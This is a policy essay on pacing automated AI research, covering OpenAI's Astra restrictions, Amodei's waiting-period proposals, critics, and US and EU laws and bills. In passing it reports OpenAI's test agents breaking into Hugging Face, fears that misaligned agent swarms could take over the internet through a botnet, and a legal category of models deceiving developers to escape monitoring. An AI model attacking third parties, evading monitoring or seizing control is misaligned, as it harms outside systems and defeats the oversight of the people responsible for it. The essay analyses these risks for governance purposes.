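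During the pause, OpenAI kept running experiments on Astra, its most capable class of models. Until 6 August, most of the computing power in those experiments went to testing safety and security improvements. Some of the paused work resumed under stronger controls, while other work stayed on hold.

On 7 August, early evidence suggested that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's safety policy, so the company required staff to run it in more secure environments. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

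OpenAI's figures imply that the other models started with almost three times as much computing power as Astra, so a 17.2% rise in their share nearly cancelled a 59.2% fall in Astra's. If the total started at 100 units, Astra went from about 25 to 10 and the others from about 75 to 87, so the total fell by only 2 or 3 units. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* accurately describes the computing power as having "moved rather than stopped".

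If the aim was to keep Astra, whose hacking ability may be superhuman, out of poorly secured environments, the restriction worked, and it doesn't matter much what the chips were used for next. But it would be a poor way to slow AI research as a whole, because researchers can try a training method on another model and apply it to Astra once the restrictions ease.

The substitution probably wasn't perfect, since researchers had presumably chosen Astra for a reason and learned less from their second choice. The figures also cover only one week of reinforcement learning and start from a period when OpenAI was already using Astra unusually, so I wouldn't expect exactly 85% next time. Still, a partial pause meant to slow research would have to limit total computing power or specify what the freed chips may be used for. OpenAI similarly says that debates about pace should cover how best to use restricted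 computing power. A company could promise the freed chips to alignment research, for example, but OpenAI doesn't report how much of the 17.2% was used that way.

The pause is decent evidence that OpenAI will give up two weeks of important training after a serious accident, but weak evidence that it will limit automated research. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, the same month as the restrictions on Astra, though OpenAI notes that it also had far more computing power than in 2025.

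### The employees' letter

On 28 July, while the training pause was still in force, employees of frontier AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that 1,224 of them eventually signed. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatures on the first day. The signatories warn that capabilities could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder notes that they want the ability to slow development but don't call for a slowdown now.

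Mowshowitz reproduces a rough tally, based on LinkedIn's staff numbers, in which about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed by then, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's. These shares are small, but the signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Among the large American developers, only Musk's xAI was notably absent.

The signatories disagree about what should happen next. Leo Gao of OpenAI thinks the world is in "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and must coordinate to slow down if it is to survive. A colleague who signed under the name viemccoy opposes stopping altogether. Ball doesn't know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary, but thinks it would be negligent not to plan for one. Geoff Penington, also of OpenAI, wrote that he used to wish "big training wins" were easier to find and now rather wishes they were harder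 to find.

Soares accused the signatories of "softpedaling". He says experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%, and that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, officials would close it immediately. Mowshowitz thinks Soares is too harsh and that the letter needed vague wording to get so many signatures. Soares is right that the letter understates what some of its signatories fear. But officials already have the power to close a bridge, while the signatories are asking for someone to create a comparable power over AI.

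The signatories' position is consistent, but it doesn't justify going as fast as possible in the meantime. If AI developers have no reliable way to stop, they would normally have reason to slow down until they do. The signatories can reply with the competitive argument that competitors are close behind and would catch up with any developer that slowed down.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei went further in his 12 September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", writing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He reached this view because AI was starting to help build its successors across the industry, including at Anthropic, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within six to twelve months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. According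 to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he believed that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if companies used it to work on alignment.

He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that they can check its training and safety practices and report incidents.
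2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Competitors who agree to limit what they produce may break antitrust law, so they would need a government exemption.
3. Democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, perhaps including a "speed limit" on RSI. Amodei compares this to the SALT agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles, and thinks it is only just possible.

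Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objects that Anthropic committed only to the first step. Evaluators let others see what Anthropic is doing but don't slow it down, and the steps that would slow it down depend on other people. This describes the September plan fairly, but the evaluators would still help with the later steps, because rivals are more likely to keep to a limit if they can trust someone to check it.

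Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* rightly treats neither Altman's nor Musk's reply as an endorsement of the whole plan, because Musk made no commitment and Altman agreed only to admit evaluators, which slows nobody down. The idea also had some support outside the industry. A week earlier, in a statement from the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers who wrote three state AI laws had called on the companies to pace development together. President Trump and China's *Global Times* both rejected Amodei's proposal.

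Over the next two months, OpenAI and Anthropic took some measures to slow development but kept releasing frontier models, the Bulgarian news site Actualno reports in *Страх от загуба на контрол*. They said they meant to slow the work, not stop it, which is consistent with their limited earlier promises.

### The five principles of November

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believed it could be built safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he wrote, "we would stop". But he was also convinced that companies need to "slow down enough to navigate it safely", as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety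 concerns* quotes him.

The essay sets out five principles for laws on companies at or near the frontier, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes in detail:

1. **Risk assessments.** A company must assess the risks of a new frontier model before it starts training the model or using it internally, as well as before release. It must also disclose serious incidents.
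2. **Testing and audits.** A government agency, or a third party the government licenses, tests the models. If the risk to society is unacceptable, the authorities can block the release, internal use or training of a model through a defined procedure.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Independent evaluators get access close to that of employees.
4. **A waiting period.** After training a model that is much more capable than earlier ones, a company waits 60 to 90 days before using it to make the next generation more capable. An agency can extend the wait.
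5. **Safety standards that rise with capability.** The authorities can stop the training or deployment of a model that reaches a set level of capability without matching safety and security.

Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with every rule.

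The first, second and fifth principles would apply to training as well as release. That matters for automated research because a company can use a model to build its successor without selling either one.

### What Anthropic did without a law

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) from thieves and to improve its alignment. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay. The company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January.

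The company also moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to safety and related work, and is moving more than a hundred others. It began requiring especially secure computers for its most sensitive models. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the company is holding back general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

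Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That closeness makes the delay a real risk for Anthropic. But in September he had wanted an extra year or two, and six weeks is about a ninth of a year. Smaller-scale research also continued, so Anthropic could spend the delay finding better methods and use them in January. The staff moves may be a more meaningful sacrifice, since staff who are securing a model's weights can't also be improving its capabilities.

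Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay as a risk to investors in its October filing for the share offering. Tech Trenches accepts that the delay is real, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. METR's embedded staff could presumably check the dates, which would be a good early use of their access.

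Anthropic's shares closed almost 16% higher on the day of the essay. Tech Trenches, writing about a 7% rise that morning, concludes that investors didn't see the six-week delay as a cost. I don't think we can tell from the share price, because investors had known about a delay since October and might have priced it in before trading began, and index funds had to buy the shares that day.

### How much a waiting period slows research

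Anthropic is also trying a shorter version of the fourth principle. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research to make future models more capable. It can use the model for safety and security work once it has judged the model safe to use internally. Amodei likens the wait to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor to keep the chain reaction from running away.

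How much a wait slows things down depends heavily on how long each generation takes to develop. If each generation begins only when the wait after the previous one ends, then:

generations per year = 365 / (days of development + days of waiting)

| Development time | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
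| 5 days | 73 | 19 | 5.6 | 3.8 |

If a company takes 180 days to develop each generation, a 14-day wait reduces the number of generations it can complete by about 7%, and a 90-day wait reduces it by only a third. If development takes 30 days, the 90-day wait reduces the number by three quarters. However fast AI gets at research, a company that waits 90 days each time can't complete more than about four generations a year. A waiting period has little effect while development is slow and becomes much stricter if research speeds up, which is a good property in a speed limit.

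The table exaggerates the effect, however, because it assumes that nobody works on the next model during the wait. In practice, people could carry on with help from older models. Suppose they work half as fast that way, and the next model needs 30 days of work at full speed. During a 14-day wait they would do seven days' worth, and they would finish the other 23 afterwards. That makes 37 days, or about ten generations a year instead of eight. With a 90-day wait, they would finish the next model in 60 days, before they were allowed to use the last one, and would complete six generations a year instead of three.

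A waiting period sets a minimum time between finishing a model and using it to build others, but it doesn't set a minimum time between models. It could still help prevent the runaway loop in which each new model immediately speeds up work on the next. A regulator who wanted to limit the number of model generations would have to limit training as well.

Companies might also try to avoid triggering the wait. If it applies only when a model is much more capable than its predecessors, a company could make many small improvements, each too small to count. It could put an unfinished version of a model to work before training officially ends. Or it could describe ordinary research as safety work, which is easy when the company itself decides which is which, as Tech Trenches complains Anthropic does. A law could deal with the small improvements by adding up all the progress since the last wait, but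 catching the other two tactics would require inspectors who know the research well.

Slowing down reduces the danger, and doesn't just postpone it, only if researchers use the extra time to find faults they would otherwise have missed. Suppose each generation of AI had a 98% chance of staying aligned. If a company built twelve generations in a year, the chance that all of them stayed aligned would be about 78%. If it built only three, the chance would be about 94%. But if the company learned nothing from the delay, the chance would still fall to about 78% by the time it reached the twelfth generation.

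Two weeks is probably too short for much of that. METR needed eleven weeks to assess Anthropic's acceleration, and examining a new model's values might be harder. A wait of 60 to 90 days is closer to what a serious outside assessment takes, and the option to extend it matters because evaluators may find something alarming just before the wait ends.

Even so, the 14-day rule addresses the charge of inconsistency more directly than OpenAI's pause does, because it limits how a company uses AI to build better AI. The rule puts little burden on Anthropic at present. It will be better tested when development cycles get shorter and a rival that doesn't wait starts to pull ahead.

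### Making progress public

No one can enforce a limit on the speed of AI development without knowing how fast companies are progressing. OpenAI says that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track our progress toward RSI", and that it will keep publishing such information even without a requirement. Pachocki would go further by turning voluntary safety policies into "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

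OpenAI's figures on Astra show why disclosure helps. Without them, an outsider who heard that OpenAI had restricted its best model might reasonably have thought its research had slowed. But OpenAI chose which figures to publish, and could stop publishing them if they became embarrassing. A legal requirement would be more useful if it made every company report the same measures on fixed dates.

Someone would first have to decide what to measure. OpenAI admits that simple indicators, such as the amount of code its teams write, are hard to interpret, while better ones, such as how often agents succeed at real research tasks, are difficult to develop and check. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the policy framework OpenAI published in June specified preemption, which would stop states from making their own rules, much more fully than the measurement methods, threshold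 definitions and assessors that the rest of the framework relies on. If Congress adopted the parts that are ready, companies would get relief from state laws long before anyone could measure their progress. Amodei avoids this problem by insisting that states stay free to go further, though he too leaves a great deal for regulators to define.

### Critics who want a pause

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks pacing isn't enough. Mowshowitz reports that, in three days of talks and an interview after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Christiano predicted very rapid progress and said AI might take over within six to twelve months. Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also became more worried. Eli Lifland moved his median date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027,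 and his group would ideally like an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

If Christiano is right about the timing, a six-week delay uses up much of the remaining time without solving the problem. A 90-day wait might not be enough either, because it ends on a set date whether or not the model is safe, while his pause would end only when safety had improved.

Amodei's plan is closer to Christiano's proposal than his rejection of a pause suggests, since two of his principles would let the authorities stop training. The main difference is that Christiano's proposal would make companies stop now and show that it is safe to continue, while Amodei's would let them continue until the authorities find that a risk is unacceptable or a standard unmet. This difference matters a lot if the tests are as ambiguous as Anthropic says.

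In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz questions Amodei's reasons for rejecting a pause. One is a worry about authoritarian states, which applies only to a pause that leaves them out, so Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. Amodei's other reasons are the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes this or how he would discover in time that he was wrong. I think this is the most important gap in Amodei's essay, because Anthropic's promise to stop depends on its ability to notice when it should.

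Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about state laws and liability, but doubts that the principles have enough "teeth". A company could write a risk report that satisfies the law and tells regulators almost nothing. He accuses Anthropic of already doing something like this, because it wrote one framework to comply with a California law and kept a separate safety policy of its own. He also says that the embedded evaluators haven't received the full access the companies promised, partly because the companies need to protect trade secrets.

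### Critics who fear the cure

Other people think Amodei's plan would do too much. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) repeats the charge of regulatory capture, arguing that large firms can best absorb the costs. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) suggests that the outside evaluators would come from a small community with financial and personal ties to Anthropic. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei writes for pages about aligning AI but never discusses how to align the officials who could shut it down.

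The complaint about costs is partly valid for mandatory audits, but much less so for the waiting period. A start-up whose models don't advance the frontier wouldn't have to wait. The leading companies would, and their followers could use the time to catch up, so the rule would be an odd way for a market leader to protect its lead.

Hot Air's point about evaluators is stronger, because the field is small and even METR had to manage a conflict of interest when it assessed Anthropic. Governments could reduce this problem by choosing the evaluators themselves and using more than one organisation. Le Pogam's worry is harder to answer, because any agency that can stop a dangerous project can also stop a harmless one, or one whose owner the president dislikes. A fixed waiting period is probably the safest of these powers to give an official, since it applies automatically and then ends. The power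 to block training is much easier to abuse, and Amodei's "defined procedure" would need to include a right of appeal.

Anthropic's rivals could also gain on it if it slowed down voluntarily. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. A US law requiring a slowdown would apply to Google too, but not to developers in China.

Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A wait between generations would shrink that lead if Chinese developers kept up the pace American companies would have had without it. If progress depends only on the number of generations, adding a 90-day wait to a 180-day cycle slows American progress by a third. The lead then shrinks by four months a year, so a six-month lead lasts a year and a half. Adding the same wait to a 30-day cycle slows progress by three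 quarters, and a six-month lead is gone in eight months.

This calculation is pessimistic because Chinese developers would probably slow down too if they had fewer American advances to copy, and people could keep working with older models during the wait. Amodei also wants to protect the lead with tighter controls on advanced chips and on copying American models. The calculation still suggests that the United States could keep a waiting period on its own for a while, as long as development cycles stay long. If automated research shortens them to a month, the wait will matter most for safety at the same time as it does the most damage to the American lead, unless China waits too.

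## How governments have responded

Most safety laws apply when a company sells something. A carmaker can't sell a car that fails its crash tests, but it can build nearly anything in its own workshop, because a car there can't hurt many people. An AI model may do its most dangerous work before anyone sells it. Suppose a company trains a model in January, spends until July using it to design a successor, and releases only the successor. A law on released models would apply to the successor but not to the model that designed it.

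A government that wants to control automated AI research has to regulate how companies use AI internally. It could require companies to report that use, inspect it, or stop it. Neither the United States nor the European Union yet limits how much of their AI research companies may automate.

### The White House

President Trump rejected a slowdown on 14 September, two days after Amodei first called for one. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever wanted regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", and he called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The next week he told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports. He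 seems to have meant AI in general, since he has ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

Trump's question is fair, and one possible answer is regulatory capture, as Sacks suspects. But if strong regulation really would bankrupt the companies, their requests for it are some evidence that they are afraid.

On 29 September Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The accord focuses on voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors, and leaves room for regulation later, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). An auditor could examine how a company uses its unreleased models, but under a voluntary accord the company decides how much to show the auditor, as Anthropic did with METR.

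Five days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to recommend what role the government should play, so its report should arrive in early February 2027. At its first meeting it asked the president's science advisers to study three areas, according to *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (RedState, 2026). One of them, "model control and accountability", could include automated research. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the task force has since told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. This makes the accord more demanding, though a company that missed the deadline would apparently break its promise without breaking any law.

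Clayton had already rejected a pause. In an interview quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, he argued that America shouldn't back away while other countries develop the technology, and that existing consumer protection and product liability laws can deal with the harms. He compared AI to aviation, where he said the government "promoted both aviation and safety at the same time".

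Aviation regulation supports Clayton's critics more than it supports Clayton. American regulators certify an airliner's design before it carries passengers, and even an experimental aircraft needs a certificate before its first flight. A similar rule for AI would require a company to get permission before using a new model in its own research. That rule would be much stricter than anything in the accord.

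The administration comes closest to covering internal use in its plans for incident reports. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) says that the task force is considering making such reports mandatory. Clayton gave the example of Anthropic's agents submitting 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. A rule written with that case in mind would presumably cover models under test. But the government would learn about accidents and might learn nothing about research that was going smoothly and very fast.

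In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest frontier models, citing unspecified national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Anthropic had to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Days before the Commerce Department's order, Trump had signed an executive order setting up federal agency reviews of new frontier models, which Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes as voluntary. After such a suspension, a company may feel pressure to agree to a voluntary review. The Commerce Department's order restricted who could use the models, so it doesn't show that the government would intervene to slow research.

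### Bills before Congress

Congress has held hearings on frontier AI but hasn't passed a law on it. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Republican Senator Josh Hawley called for new rules, including a law to make companies liable when their AI agents attack someone. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) notes that this put him at odds with much of his party.

Liability can cover some internal use of AI models. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in one of OpenAI's own tests, and under a law like Hawley's, Hugging Face could presumably sue whether or not OpenAI had released the model. But nobody can sue until someone has been harmed, and a model that passes an unnoticed fault on to its successor hasn't yet harmed anyone. Clayton's reliance on product liability has the same weakness.

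Three broader bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills differ considerably in how they treat internal use of these models.

The oldest bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It applies to developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations and would have independent organisations review them. The commerce secretary could issue an emergency order to suspend a model's "development, deployment, or internal use" if this "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Trahan has since rewritten the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the new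 version adds disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement.

The power to suspend internal use is strong, but the word "imminent" could make it hard to invoke in time. If small faults compound over many generations of models, there may be no point at which anyone can show that a catastrophe is about to happen. The audits might be more useful because they don't depend on an emergency.

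Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require a company to get a licence before it releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this looks much like the system the Trump administration already runs informally. Licensing releases does little to regulate a model that a company keeps for its own researchers.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest towards controlling automated research. It is still a discussion draft, by the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before release. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could hold a company to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this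 would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

This is the closest thing in American legislation to the speed limit Amodei has asked for, and CAISI would have to choose what to limit. Inputs such as computing power are easier to measure than capabilities, but automated research lets a company do more with the same inputs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rules let a company double its training compute each year, and that better algorithms normally make each unit of compute three times as useful each year. Effective compute then grows sixfold a year. If agents double the yearly gain from algorithms to six times, effective compute grows twelvefold, even though the company still obeys the rules. A limit on capabilities would catch this, but would depend on tests that Anthropic already finds ambiguous.

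The requirement for human oversight has a similar problem, because a regulator would have to decide whether a committee provides "meaningful" oversight when it approves a design it can't understand. If CAISI accepted the committee's signature as enough, companies could automate nearly everything else.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, though the commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately. If Congress passed it on the first day of its new session in January 2027, the main rules would start in July 2028, four months after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.

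### Proposals for a ban

Other lawmakers want to prohibit the most dangerous work. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department writes safety rules. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The pause would apply to companies' internal work, and Casar says the bill targets recursive self-improvement.

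The scope of the ban depends on how the bill defines superintelligence. Crowell & Moring's summary lists several criteria, including the ability to accelerate AI research. If meeting that one were enough, the ban might cover Claude today, since METR thinks AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research. If a system had to meet all of them, the ban might allow a company to automate its research completely with a system that failed one of the others.

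Three further proposals name recursive self-improvement directly:

- Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill to prohibit models capable of it until a set of federal safeguards is in place.
- Abdul El-Sayed, a senator-elect from Michigan, wants to ban both it and superintelligence.
- Senator Maria Cantwell would make developers report "unsafe recursive self-improvement" promptly, along with other serious incidents.

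Khanna's approach covers a model based on what it could do, so it might also stop a company from using a capable model for medical research. El-Sayed's would forbid the activity, so regulators would need to watch what companies do with their models. Cantwell's is the mildest and probably the easiest to pass, but somebody would have to define "unsafe", and if companies defined it, they might report very little.

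In a letter of 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper asked both candidates to lead the Senate Democrats for a "day-one plan" to regulate AI that would "consider banning Recursive Self-Improvement", so that AI systems couldn't advance by themselves beyond human control (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He complained that the Senate was acting "too slowly" and also proposed a select committee on AI. Chuck Schumer won the contest on 1 December but hasn't said whether he supports a joint committee on AI that his opponent backed.

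Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Politico reported in October that the draft would let a federal judge suspend a model at the Commerce Department's request, but only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. It would forbid any other part of the government from suspending a model's development or internal use. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA.

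The draft would also have overridden some state laws. About six weeks later, in his second essay, Amodei asked for broader powers to stop training and for states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. Either Anthropic changed its position, or it asks for more in public than it does in private. It could show which by publishing a revised draft.

### The votes for a law

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. Overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Any bill that doesn't pass before January must start again in the new Congress.

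An exit poll found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. That gives politicians a reason to act on AI, but the question didn't separate voters who fear losing control of AI from those angry about electricity bills. A law on data centres could satisfy many of these voters without affecting automated research.

### States and Europe

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a plan that explains, among other things, how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They must send the state's emergency office a summary of those assessments, by default every three months. They also have 15 days to report critical safety incidents, including certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring.

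These rules were a real advance because they make companies tell a government about risks from models they haven't released. But companies assess those risks themselves, and although the state can fine them for breaking the rules, it can't stop them from automating their research. A company that plans to hand most of its research to AI could comply by describing that plan accurately.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's law closely but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as dealing with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, none of which limits the speed of AI development.

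The Trump administration has tried to stop states from going further. In December 2025 it issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Two months later the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader to oppose a Republican's bill that would have required safety plans and incident reports. The White House called the bill "unfixable", and it died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

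The first version of the FRONTIER Act would have replaced much of what the states require. The technology industry prefers this because it wants one national standard instead of a different one in each state. Trahan's new version would let states keep laws that are more protective, and Hashim and colleagues say that none of the three main bills now overrides those laws.

The European Union has the broadest binding law on frontier models. Its AI Act requires companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Companies may sign a code of practice to help show that they comply. The code lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks that signatories must always assess, and mentions AI that autonomously creates or improves other AI as one way this could happen.

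Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. It can also restrict a model or take it off the European market.

That last power applies to automated research only indirectly. The Act mostly covers models that a company sells in Europe, though under the code companies should consider such a model's risks while still developing it. A model that an American company never sells, and uses only to design its next one, probably falls largely outside the Act. The Commission could ask about the successor, but the research that produced it would already be over.

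### Why policymakers disagree

Clayton opposes a slowdown mainly because of competition between countries. "The risk of not being first is high", he said in an interview quoted by STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). If a hostile government automated its AI research first, Americans might face its systems with no say in how safe they were. This is a serious objection to a ban that bound only American companies, but a much weaker one to audits and incident reports, which take little time and might make it harder for foreign spies to steal a model.

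Supporters of slower regulation worry about passing bad rules. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said in September that Congress can't rush AI legislation. His position has some support because recursive self-improvement is hard to define, and a badly written ban could outlaw ordinary coding tools. But waiting is risky if research is speeding up, and Congress could require reports now while it works on the definitions for a ban.

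Trump dismisses executives who ask for regulation, but many Democrats see their own distrust of the companies as a reason to regulate them. Senator Elizabeth Warren argues that Congress must police technology billionaires because they can't be trusted to police themselves. In MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, Schiff gives a more sympathetic explanation, blaming the profit motive and a "collective action problem", which is also Anthropic's reason for not pausing alone.

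In a letter of 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and allied advocacy groups drew the Senate's attention to the gap in most existing rules (ARI, 2026). They asked for binding government standards and for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally".

Sanders relies more on fear of losing control of AI. On 2 December he told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency" and cited its creators' warnings that it could wipe out humanity (Phillips, 2026, *Call Me A Radical*). Some people who build AI agree with him, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI and supported the Sanders-Casar bill because superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and "we shouldn't be playing such games". People who share this fear can accept falling behind China more easily than Clayton can, because they think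 whoever builds an uncontrollable system first will lose along with everyone else.

The main measures compare as follows:

| Measure | Binding or voluntary | Covers internal use? | Power to stop work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord (September 2026) | Voluntary | As far as companies let auditors look | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | Advises the president; may propose mandatory incident reports | Possibly, through those reports | No |
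| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Yes, through risk plans and reports | No |
| EU AI Act | Binding; the code of practice is voluntary | Partly, for models a company later sells in Europe | Can take a model off the European market |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill; would be binding | Yes | Yes, if a catastrophic risk is imminent |
| MONITOR Act | Bill; would be binding | Its licence applies to release | Can block a release |
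| SAFE AI Act | Draft; would be binding | Yes, with tests before internal use | Yes, and can limit the pace of development |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill; would be binding | Yes | Yes, through a ban and a pause |
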